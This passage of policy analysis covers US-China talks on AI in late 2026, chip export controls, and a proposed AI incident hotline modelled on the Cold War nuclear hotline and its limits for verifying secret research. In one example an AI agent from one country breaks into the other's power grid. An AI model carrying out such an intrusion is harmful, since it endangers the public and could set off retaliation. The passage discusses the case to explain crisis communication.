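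Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi said the two countries should communicate more to guard against AI's security risks and keep it under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) reported that the United States tightened its limits on advanced AI chip exports to China just before the meeting. Those limits may slow China's progress and so give the United States more time to respond to a secret advance. They also give Chinese buyers a reason to hide where their chips are, which would make a future chip register less reliable.

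*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the new channel to the nuclear hotline, which Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 after important messages had taken hours to get through during the Cuban missile crisis. A fast connection can keep one side from mistaking an accident for an attack. If an AI agent from one country broke into the other's power grid, for example, a quick explanation might prevent retaliation.

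But neither side could tell from the hotline whether the other's messages were true. For that, the two countries relied on satellites and later inspectors. The AI channel has the same limitation and is also designed for incidents. A developer that secretly speeds up its research may cause no incident, and its government would have no reason to report the breach. The channel could still help with a slowdown if inspectors or intelligence agencies found something suspicious, because one government could ask the other for an explanation before deciding to race.

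The two countries signed the first treaty to limit their long-range missiles in 1972, nine years after they set up the hotline, once they could check compliance by satellite. Plan A allows three years between setting up the AI channel and reaching a deal.
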